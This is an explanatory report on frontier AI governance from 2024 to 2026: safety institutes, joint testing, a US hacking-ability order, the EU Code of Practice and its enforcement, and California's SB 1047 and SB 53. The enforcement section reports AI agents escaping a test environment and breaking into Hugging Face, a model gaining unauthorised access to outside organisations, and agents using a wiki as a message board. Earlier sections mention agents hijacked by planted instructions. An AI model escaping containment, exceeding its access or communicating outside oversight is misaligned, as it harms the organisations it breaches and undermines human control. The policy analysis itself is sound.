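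Neither institute could have stopped it, because neither can block a release or compel a company to hand over a model. The American institute's access rested on agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed in August 2024. The Congressional Research Service notes that these did not provide for public transparency about the tests or include every frontier developer. Britain also relies on consent. In November 2026 its prime minister, Andy Burnham, was still asking companies to be open and offering them the institute's help with independent evaluation (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026).

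### The new names

| Body | Name at founding | Later names |
|---|---|---|
| Summit series | AI Safety Summit (Bletchley, November 2023) | AI Seoul Summit (May 2024), AI Action Summit (Paris, February 2025), AI Impact Summit (New Delhi, February 2026) |
| British institute | AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | AI Security Institute (February 2025) |
| American institute | US AI Safety Institute (November 2023) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (June 2025); Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (autumn 2026) |
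| Network | International Network of AI Safety Institutes (November 2024) | International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (December 2025) |

Britain renamed its institute three days after the Paris summit, where Britain and the United States had declined to sign the final declaration. The technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the institute would concentrate on risks with security implications, such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This narrowed the institute's remit, but mostly by dropping the concerns of the AI ethics faction. Weapons and loss of control, the subjects the safety community cares about most, stayed on the agenda.

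The British institute's later work confirms this. On its home page, the AI Security Institute still describes its aim as making advanced AI safe, secure and beneficial. Its featured work includes large experiments on how AI models persuade people, published in the journal Science, which go beyond a narrow focus on security. Another project measured how far open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed models at hacking. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, but two recent Chinese models were only four to seven months behind. This matters for every safety rule that depends on a developer controlling access, because nobody can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded.

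The American change went deeper. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, made CAISI the industry's main contact in government for voluntary testing. He told it to focus on demonstrable risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, to assess foreign AI systems, and to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. By May 2026, CAISI had renegotiated its existing agreements with companies to reflect Lutnick's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's announcement that month, *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

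CAISI kept much of the old institute's testing method. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. It found that AI agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times more likely than agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions planted to hijack them. The biggest change was in the choice of target. The old institute had published the weaknesses of an American company's new model, while CAISI used this evaluation to argue for buying American models.

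The network was the last of these bodies to drop the word "safety". MLex's *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without 'safety'* (2025) reported the change. The UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed it to long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. It also stressed that public trust is vital to AI adoption, which is a commercial argument for testing and very different from the Bletchley declaration. But the network had worked mainly on measurement from the start, so the new name describes its work more accurately than the old one.

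### What the network has produced

The network has run three joint testing exercises. In the first, finished in time for the San Francisco meeting, American, British and Singaporean teams tested Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. They tested its general academic knowledge, its performance in several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering questions about a given text. The main purpose was to learn how institutes could test together, and the exercise was not an attempt to certify the model.

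Singapore led the second test, which had clearer findings. The participants translated more than 6,000 prompts and used them to test two open-weight models in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered violent crime, non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. An AI model and human reviewers both judged the answers. The strength of the safeguards and the reliability of the AI judge varied with the language and the type of harm. A developer that tests only in English, or relies only on an AI judge, may therefore overestimate how safe its product is in other languages.

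The third exercise turned to AI agents, which carry out tasks instead of only answering questions. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cybersecurity. Agent testing was so new that the participants concentrated more on the methods than on the scores. The published list of participants named every member of the network except the United States.

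In February 2026 the network set out eight points of agreement in the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. The network agreed that evaluators should decide what a test is for before they design it, check the transcripts for errors, report their uncertainty, and describe each test separately. They should publish enough about their methods for others to repeat their work, and state the main findings in terms non-specialists can follow. They should match their effort to each test's purpose, drawing out a model's best performance in some tests and its ordinary performance in others. They should also consider different languages and cultures.

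These modest rules address real failures, such as the gaps in Anthropic's early evaluations. If two institutes put equal effort into testing and record their methods, a difference in their scores is more likely to reflect a difference between the models.

The members left five questions open:

1. Should an evaluation rest on a risk model, meaning a theory of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm?
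2. What should evaluators test first when money, people and time are short?
3. Which details should they publish, and which would help someone reproduce a dangerous ability?
4. How flexible should report templates be?
5. How should they test a whole AI system, with its tools and surroundings, as opposed to the model alone?

The members had not agreed on the first question, whether every evaluation needs a theory connecting its score to real-world harm. This question matters most for policy because a high score on a biology test does not show that a model would help someone build a weapon. A legislator or company that attaches duties to the score therefore needs such a theory.

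The network's members completed their first guidance document in time for a meeting in Seoul in the summer of 2026. According to the AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the document covers how third-party evaluators should set objectives, choose benchmarks, keep results comparable, draw out a model's abilities, keep logs, and fix faults. It builds on NIST's guidance, so American work still contributes to the network's standards.

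Three members also published answers to open questions. Singapore's institute recommends building realistic test environments and judging how a system reached a result as well as the result. France's institute recommends first identifying the decision a test will inform, then using quick tests to find where deeper ones are worthwhile. Canada's institute argues for as much transparency as possible, except about dangerous details such as weapons data and jailbreak methods. The network plans to work on agents next. Its guidance doesn't bind companies or even member governments, as the American institute demonstrated the same summer.

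### Mythos and the June order

Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos in April 2026, though no federal rule required it to. The model's ability to find software vulnerabilities alarmed the White House. CSIS reports that officials then explored government review before release, for the first time under Trump's administration. Kevin Hassett, the director of the National Economic Council, spoke of an order under which models with serious security implications would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". That is close to the licensing Altman suggested to the Senate in 2023.

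CAISI could act quickly because it already had testers and agreements with model developers. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their models before release and do joint research. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI* notes that these built on the 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. CAISI now had agreements with five leading American developers, up from two under Biden.

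The order shrank before Trump signed it. On 21 May he cancelled a signing ceremony because he feared the text could weaken America's lead in AI. The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* says the abandoned draft required a 90-day review. Other press coverage that week called the plan voluntary, and CSIS describes hesitation between a mandatory and a voluntary review. The length is less disputed, since Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access* also reports a cut from 90 days to 30.

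Under the order that Trump signed on 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), national security agencies build a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government secrets, decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then ask whether its model is covered. If it is, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. Those partners can use the early access to strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order explicitly does not authorise mandatory licensing or clearance.

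This trigger measures what a model can do, unlike the compute thresholds in Biden's order and the state laws. A small model that hacks well can qualify, which removes one of the main weaknesses of compute thresholds. But the benchmark covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that hacked poorly but could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside this order.

Ten days later, the government also used compulsion. According to CSIS, it issued an export control directive on 12 June that blocked non-US citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model. No safety institute has had that much power over a developer. But the directive restricted users by citizenship, so it did not cover Americans with bad intentions.

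Officials finished the voluntary testing framework by its August deadline, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. It was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Days later the government gave 132 pages of records to Protect Democracy, a non-profit that had sued for them. Marcus (2026), in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*, judged that the records revealed the framework only "very partly".

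There is some reason to keep the test secret, since publishing a hacking benchmark could help attackers and let developers train their models to pass. Secrecy about who decides, and how, is harder to defend. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and rules on whether a model meets it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. It proposes two changes that would leave the benchmark secret: government-funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, would check the assessments, and NIST would publish criteria for choosing trusted partners.

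Developers may feel less free to refuse than the order suggests. The law firm Ropes & Gray warns in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the review periods and the trusted-partner tier could lead to an expectation that companies comply. The Congressional Research Service stresses instead that a major developer could decline to take part, or that 30 days could be too short to find the risks. Some developers could feel pressure to comply while others refuse, because a company with large government contracts has more to lose by refusing than one without them.

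### The American institute after the order

The June order does not mention CAISI. It gives NIST's director a consulting role and puts the NSA in charge of deciding which models matter. Within about a week, *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (Hsiao, 2026) relayed a report that the administration had told the Commerce Department's testing body to stop publishing its findings on leading models. In August, members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped.

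CAISI was also short of leaders and money. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, and NIST's director, Arvind Raman, took over as acting head (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported on 8 November that the institute still had no permanent head and had lost other staff. It receives $10 million a year, which is about an eighth of the British institute's budget and about what a developer with $10 billion in annual revenue takes in every nine hours.

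By then the institute had also become CAISSI. The change followed a wider federal switch from "artificial intelligence" to Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", which some experts find more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026) in *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*. In a more consequential change, the White House had recently asked the institute's officials to report informally to one of its offices, according to two former officials cited in an Associated Press report carried by ABC News. Critics fear that political staff could alter or soften findings to suit the industry. Others think that closeness to the president could bring the institute more prominence and money. The critics' worry is more serious while the reports stay unpublished, because outsiders cannot check the White House's account of the findings against the reports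 themselves.

### Surviving capacity and a narrower mission

The evidence that safety influence lasted is strongest for technical capacity. Trump revoked the order that shaped Biden's AI policy but kept the testing institute, and his AI Action Plan called for research on controlling AI systems and for a wider supply of evaluations. Because the institute still existed, it could sign agreements with developers within a month of Mythos appearing. NIST counted more than 40 completed evaluations by May, according to The AI Tea. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that a committee approved a bill by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, to write the institute into law.

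An institute's capacity is less useful to the public when only the government and the developer see the results. Between 2024 and 2026, the American institute gained access to more companies, but voters, legislators and other researchers could no longer see its conclusions. Its mission also narrowed. The Congressional Research Service describes a shift in concern from whether AI systems share human values to threats such as cyberattacks. The shift is incomplete, because a national security memorandum that Trump signed on 5 June requires agencies to ensure that the AI they adopt is steerable and controllable. But that requirement protects the government's own operations, and a model that is safe enough for a government agency to use can still be dangerous when others use it.

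Britain shows that a security label need not have these effects. Its institute kept publishing under the new name, and its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), briefed the prime minister on the growing risks at the end of November in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) quotes them as believing, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. The safety community had been making both arguments since before Bletchley, and now a government body was making them based on its own research.

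HM Treasury also announced an additional £120 million for the British institute's testing and research and for technical standards, more than ten times the American institute's annual funding (*Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Burnham wants the G20, the group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on keeping AI under human control. The British institute is to publish proposed international standards before the group's next meeting, in Miami. Two of Burnham's four principles are that developers report incidents quickly and that independent experts can check how they manage risk. His government has so far asked companies to cooperate on both, and the institute still cannot require them to.

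## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

The European Union, unlike Britain, can compel developers to cooperate. Its AI Act, in force since August 2024, applies to any company that offers a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever it is based. A Code of Practice explains how developers can comply. CSIS finds that the European rules cover more models, more risks and more kinds of harm than any current American state law.

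### Two tiers of models

A general-purpose model can perform a wide range of tasks, so other companies can build it into many products. The Act's baseline duties for developers of these models are to write technical documentation and adopt a copyright policy. According to CSIS, these duties apply to models trained with at least 10^23 operations.

The law places heavier duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society that comes from the abilities of the most advanced models. It presumes this risk in any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, can also designate models below that threshold as having systemic risk. Developers of systemic-risk models must evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, report serious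 incidents, and keep the models secure.

The example model with 500 billion parameters and 30 trillion training tokens, which falls just short of the American threshold, would cross the European one after

10^25 ÷ (6 × 5 × 10^11) ≈ 3.3 × 10^12 tokens,

which is about a ninth of the way through its training.

In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding duties for developers of general-purpose AI models and proposed that they regulate themselves through codes of conduct. The final Act combined both approaches, with binding but broadly worded duties and a voluntary code that supplies the detail. CSIS attributes this arrangement to the newness of the technology.

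A developer that does not sign the Code has the same legal duties as one that does, but must show in some other way that it meets them. Signatories get less paperwork and more legal certainty, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They do not get immunity, since *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) states that following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

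### From the framework to the incident report

The Code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The last chapter applies only to models with systemic risk and turns the Act's four heavier duties into ten commitments.

A signatory first writes a safety framework that, like the companies' own frameworks, matches safeguards to tiers of risk. In it, the signatory also estimates when it will have a model beyond the highest tier its models have reached so far. The signatory must finish the framework at least two weeks before releasing the model and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of confirming it. At least once a year after release, the signatory must check whether the framework is still adequate and whether its staff have followed it.

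Next, the developer identifies the risks. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) lists the four that every signatory must address: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; offensive hacking; and harmful manipulation. The developer must also look for other systemic risks, such as major accidents or damage to democratic processes. For each risk it finds, it writes scenarios of how the harm could happen.

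To analyse each risk, the developer then studies literature, past incidents and forecasts, tests the model, works out how its abilities could lead to harm, and estimates the risk. It continues to monitor the model after release. Signatories must therefore model each risk as well as test for it, a requirement the network of safety institutes could not agree on.

The developer compares the results with its risk tiers and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If it is not, the developer must add safeguards and assess the model again before going ahead. These can include filtering the training data, training the model to refuse dangerous requests, screening what users ask, and releasing the model in stages. The developer must also set a security goal that names the kinds of attacker it intends to keep out, including insiders.

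The developer puts all this in a model report for the AI Office, explaining why it considers the model safe enough to release. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* says that signatories keep detailed records for at least ten years but publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only when publication is needed to reduce risks. The public may therefore learn less from the European rules than from the American state laws, even though the regulator learns more.

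The deadline for reporting a serious incident after a model's release depends on the harm. According to CSIS, developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for harm to someone's health, rights or property, or to the environment.

### Where the Code asks for more than companies already did

CSIS cites a 2025 Oxford study that found a great deal of overlap between the Code and the leading developers' own frameworks. But the Code goes further in several places.

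The Code made harmful manipulation one of its four compulsory risks three months after OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion. It also requires developers to forecast when a model will reach the next risk tier, which gives the regulator some warning. The rule on unacceptable risk may matter most. Unlike Anthropic's current policy, it contains no exception for competition, which brings it close to the pause clause that Anthropic dropped. However, each signatory still writes its own definition of acceptable risk, so a developer that sets lenient tiers may never have to stop.

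Outside evaluation, the usual remedy for generous self-assessment, caused some of the fiercest arguments. The Act lets a developer evaluate its model internally, but the Code adds a duty to bring in qualified independent evaluators, with two exemptions. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), a developer is exempt if its model is comparably safe to one already proven safe, or if it cannot find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. Evaluators should get adequate access, which can include kinds of access that few outsiders had in 2025: to the model's internal activations, its chain of thought (the reasoning it writes out before answering), and the version with the fewest safeguards.

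The second exemption could be wide. The *Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) from the Frontier Model Forum, which represents leading AI companies, describes outside assessment as a "relatively nascent" field in which few organisations can do rigorous and secure work. If evaluators remain scarce, a developer can honestly report that it found none. Industry still objected that the duty went beyond the Act. Bengio, who chaired one of the working groups, replied that companies should not "grade their own homework" (CSIS reports both positions). The industry's legal objection has some force, because the Act does not mention a compulsory outside evaluator. But a developer that objects to this part of the Code can decline to sign and prove its compliance another way.

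### Three drafts and a final text

Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code, with contributions from more than 1,000 stakeholders, according to the European Office of Cyprus' *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*. The stakeholders included developers, academics, AI safety experts, copyright holders and civil society groups. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #26* (2025) dates the three drafts to November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and the final version to 10 July 2025.

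The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) had sixteen commitments for models with systemic risk, and the final version has ten. The drop exaggerates the loss because the drafters merged some commitments, so comparing individual provisions is more informative.

| Provision | Earlier draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Named risks | Six, including large-scale discrimination and automated AI research (first draft) | Four: weapons, hacking, loss of control, manipulation |
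| Other risks, such as those to fundamental rights | Optional (third draft) | Developers must consider them when compiling their list |
| Outside evaluation | A separate commitment covering risk assessment as well as tests (third draft) | A duty in an appendix covering tests, with two exemptions |
| Whistleblowers | A separate commitment against retaliation (third draft) | Part of a measure on healthy risk culture |
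| Performance indicators | Attached to the commitments (second draft) | None |

The Code's coverage of risks narrowed during drafting and then partly recovered. The third draft made it optional to assess discrimination and other threats to fundamental rights, and members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act protested to the Commission. The final text still leaves discrimination off the compulsory list, but developers must consider such risks when identifying which ones their models pose. Automated AI research also lost its separate place on the list, although the final text still treats it as a capability that can give rise to systemic risk.

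Weaker outside evaluation is the more serious loss for the safety community. A tester can report that a model helped with a step in making a weapon, but the developer decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Under the third draft, an outsider would also have examined that judgement. The whistleblower change probably matters less because, as CSIS notes, the EU's separate whistleblowing directive already provides quite strict protection.

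The chairs and vice-chairs acknowledged facing trade-offs and legal constraints but, in a statement hosted by the Future of Life Institute, judged the chapter to be the best framework of its kind. *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety*, a 2025 commentary in AI Frontiers, predicted that it would push developers towards measurably safer practices. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, more cautiously described the chapter as a minimum standard that might shape expectations elsewhere.

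In April 2025 the Trump administration wrote to the Commission to oppose the draft. EU member states accepted the final Code despite their earlier reluctance, and the AI Board, on which they sit, joined the Commission in confirming that it was an adequate way to demonstrate compliance.

### Who signed

The European Commission lists 21 companies that have signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI, and smaller firms such as Aleph Alpha, Cohere and Black Forest Labs. Many of the smaller firms have no model large enough for the safety chapter to apply.

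Google signed the Code but worried that it and the Act could slow AI development in Europe, especially if they departed from EU copyright law, delayed approvals or exposed trade secrets. OpenAI later asked California to accept the Code as a way of complying with state rules.

Elon Musk's company xAI signed only one of the Code's three chapters, Safety and Security, which was the one the safety community cared about. xAI said it supported AI safety but considered other parts of the Act and the Code harmful to innovation, and the copyright provisions an overreach.

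Meta refused to sign any part of the Code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, argued in July 2025 that the Code created legal uncertainty for developers and went far beyond the AI Act. The Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories.

Five of the nine companies that the Future of Life Institute graded in July 2026 had accepted the Code's safety chapter. Two of the five, Mistral and xAI, still received an F overall. The institute's standards are stricter than the Code's, but the grades are a reason not to treat a signature as proof of good practice.

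### The Digital Omnibus

In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, called for a two-year pause in applying the Act. They got part of what they wanted a year later, when a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delayed the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, which are used in sensitive decisions such as choosing job applicants.

*EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the Commission's powers over general-purpose models took effect on schedule, while the Omnibus moved the high-risk duties to 2027 and 2028. For example, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) notes that some organisations that use high-risk systems will not have to assess the effects on fundamental rights until 2 December 2027. The frontier safety duties therefore survived a campaign that delayed much of the rest of the Act.

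This is good evidence of durability, but political support was not the only reason for it. The technical standards for high-risk systems were late, so companies could plausibly say they did not know how to comply. Developers of frontier models had a much harder time making that argument because the Code had been finished since July 2025, and particularly after most of the leading developers had signed it.

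### Powers and penalties

The general-purpose duties began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them for another year. According to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025), existing models have until 2027.

Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models or appoint others to test them, and order a developer to reduce a risk. It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model in the EU. Before giving such an order, it usually holds a structured dialogue in which the developer can offer commitments, which the Commission can make binding. The maximum fine, according to Cornelißen, is 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also fine a developer for giving misleading answers or refusing access to a model.

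For the example developer, the maximum is $300 million, or about eleven days' revenue. The €15 million figure sets the maximum only for companies with turnover below €500 million, because 3 per cent of any larger turnover is more than €15 million.

Having to withdraw all its models from the EU could cost the developer much more than a fine. If it earns a fifth of its revenue there, or $2 billion a year, it would lose as much as the maximum fine in about 55 days. But a withdrawal would also deprive European businesses of tools they rely on, which gives the Commission a reason to avoid ordering one.

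### The first four months of enforcement

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. It also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers and appointed a lead scientific adviser to support model testing.

Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the Commission asked some of the most advanced developers how they prevent people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, said some developers had not received a request because the Commission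 was already in close contact with them.

Developers had begun to adapt before then, as OpenAI did with its Frontier Governance Framework in May. In September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed an incident report after its agents used an Austrian wiki as a message board, but would not say when the report arrived. The date matters because the Act requires developers to report serious incidents without undue delay, and Cornelißen cites press reports that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki for weeks before the company confirmed it publicly. Meanwhile, the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Officials were learning more from developers than they had a year earlier, though none of this proves that the developers had made their models safer.

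On 11 September a Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, told reporters that the Commission could recall AI models in extreme cases. He urged developers to "get their house in order". The Commission had not previously mentioned a possible recall in connection with particular incidents.

The first enforcement test of these powers is an inquiry into two incidents from the summer. OpenAI's agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. Euronews first reported the inquiry on 14 October in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Both companies had already supplied documents voluntarily. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Constantin (2026) in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*.

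Uuk reports that in November the Commission went on to ask how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed as a result. It also asked about evidence that new models are becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell urged EU leaders to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They also complained that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and asked for more capacity to check developers' claims about computing power and test results. This criticism is fair, because a regulator that cannot estimate training compute independently may not know which models have crossed the 10^25 threshold.

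*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. The Commission publicly said only that it had requested information and was assessing the replies. It had not fined either company.

The outcome may depend on the Act's research exemption, which generally covers research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. Both incidents happened during tests, so lawyers doubt that the Commission can punish the companies for them. Bloomberg's sources suggested treating the incidents instead as failures of risk assessment during internal research. The Code gives this argument some support, because its signatories, including OpenAI and Anthropic, recognise that they should assess and reduce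 risks throughout a model's life, including during development before release. But a voluntary code cannot widen the law it interprets. If the lawyers are right, the EU can recall a dangerous model from its market but may have little power over a developer whose unreleased model escapes during a test.

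## California: from SB 1047 to SB 53

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have regulated the most capable AI models from before their training began. European officials now doubt their own powers over this development stage. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, also written by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. SB 53 has the same compute threshold and also addresses catastrophic risks. But SB 1047 would have required developers to take adequate precautions, while SB 53 requires them to publish the precautions they have chosen and follow them.

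### What SB 1047 would have required

SB 1047 applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. Before training one, a developer would have had to secure it against theft, write a safety protocol, and be able to shut the model down completely. The shutdown requirement covered only copies the developer controlled.

Before release, the developer had to assess whether the model could cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill's main examples were mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from either a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or an AI system acting with little human oversight. The developer had to take reasonable care to prevent such harms and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of them.

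Reasonable care is the ordinary standard of negligence law. A court asks what a careful person in the same position would have done, and the standard can become stricter as industry practice improves. A developer could therefore have fully followed its own safety framework and still lost in court because the framework was too weak.

The bill would also have required the developer to hire an independent auditor each year from 2026 to examine its compliance. A new Board of Frontier Models would have set auditing standards and updated the definition of a covered model by regulation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a staff analysis comparing the two bills. The attorney general could have demanded unredacted safety records. Operators of large computing clusters would have had to check whether a customer intended to train a covered model.

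The largest fines applied to violations that led to death, injury, property damage or theft, or created an imminent risk to public safety. They could reach 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or 30 per cent for a repeat offence. The attorney general could also seek damages and a court order to stop the conduct.

### The opposition and the veto

OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed SB 1047, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other California Democrats in Congress. They argued that legislators should regulate harmful uses of AI rather than the technology itself, and that national security was a federal matter. They also feared that developers would stop releasing open-weight models if they were held responsible for what other people did with them. This last objection was serious because a developer cannot supervise or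 recall a model once it has been downloaded, though that is also a reason to take more care before releasing one.

Wiener made concessions on SB 1047 in August 2024, dropping a proposed regulatory agency, limiting the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and replacing a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with the duty of reasonable care. Anthropic, which had asked for changes, then concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The bill passed both houses.

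In his veto message, Newsom wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored how people used a model and would apply strict standards even to basic functions if a large system performed them. But he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe, and wrote that "severe consequences for bad actors must be clear and enforceable".

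These reasons do not explain why Newsom later signed SB 53. Like SB 1047, it covers only models above 10^26 operations and ignores how people use them, and its revenue test limits the heavier duties to fewer companies. The bills differ more in what they require of developers and in the penalties for violations. Newsom could consistently accept a poorly targeted disclosure law after rejecting a duty of care with the same flaw, because a disclosure law does less damage if legislators have misjudged which models are dangerous. Still, the penalties in SB 53 do not amount to "severe consequences".

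### "Trust but verify"

After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047. The group's report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), appeared in June 2025 and recommended a "trust but verify" approach.

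The working group argued that legislators who act before they understand a risk may lock in rules that do not work, but that if they wait for proof, the harm may come first. Developers know more about their models than anyone else, so the group wanted the state to begin by making them disclose their risk assessments, their safeguards and the reasoning that connects the two. Legislators could then base later rules on evidence. The report cited the tobacco industry as a warning, because it knew that smoking caused lung cancer and hid it.

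The working group emphasised independent evaluation as a means of verification. It suggested that whistleblower protection might extend to people who report a danger in good faith even when nobody has broken a law. It favoured mandatory incident reporting for developers and voluntary reporting for users. It also wanted officials to be able to adjust any compute threshold or replace compute with another measure.

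A good argument for beginning with disclosure is that in 2025 nobody could say with confidence what adequate protection against loss of control would look like. A court applying a duty of reasonable care would therefore have had little settled practice to go on. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative American Enterprise Institute, also calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

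It is a much weaker argument for removing audits, because an audit produces evidence that a developer's own account cannot supply. The tobacco example counts against the narrower law here, since those companies published false statements about the safety of their products. A legislature that wants evidence for later rules needs a way to check whether what it receives is true.

### How SB 53 grew and shrank

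SB 53 was a modest bill when Wiener introduced it in January 2025. It proposed protections for whistleblowers and a public computing cluster, CalCompute, for researchers who cannot afford the machines that large developers use. The state senate passed it 37 to 0.

On 9 July, three weeks after the working group reported, Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* announced amendments that required the largest AI companies to disclose their safety practices. The July version also required independent audits from 2030.

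That duty stayed in the bill for about two months, until amendments on 5 September removed it and narrowed much of the rest. The Assembly's privacy committee considered the bill again six days later. Its staff wrote that the changes were meant to answer opponents' concerns. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that the bill was weaker after lobbying by the technology industry.

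| Provision | SB 1047 as passed (2024) | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard of safety | Reasonable care; no release if the risk is unreasonable | The developer's own protocol | The developer's own framework |
| Shutdown capability | Required | None | None |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | From 2030 | None |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | None, but training must cost over $100 million | $100 million | $500 million |
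| Risk assessments of models used internally | Part of the safety records | Public | Confidential summaries to the state |
| Whistleblowers | Employees and contractors | Employees and contractors | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Who can change the scope | A state board, by regulation | The attorney general, by regulation | The legislature |
| Checks on computing customers | Required | None | None |
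| Highest fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30%, after harm or imminent risk | $10 million | $1 million per violation |

Some of these losses were small. Raising the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million exempted few established developers, because few companies with revenue in that range could afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. However, the higher threshold also exempts a start-up that has raised billions from investors but sells almost nothing. The working group had warned against thresholds based on company size because small entities such as DeepSeek can build influential and risky models.

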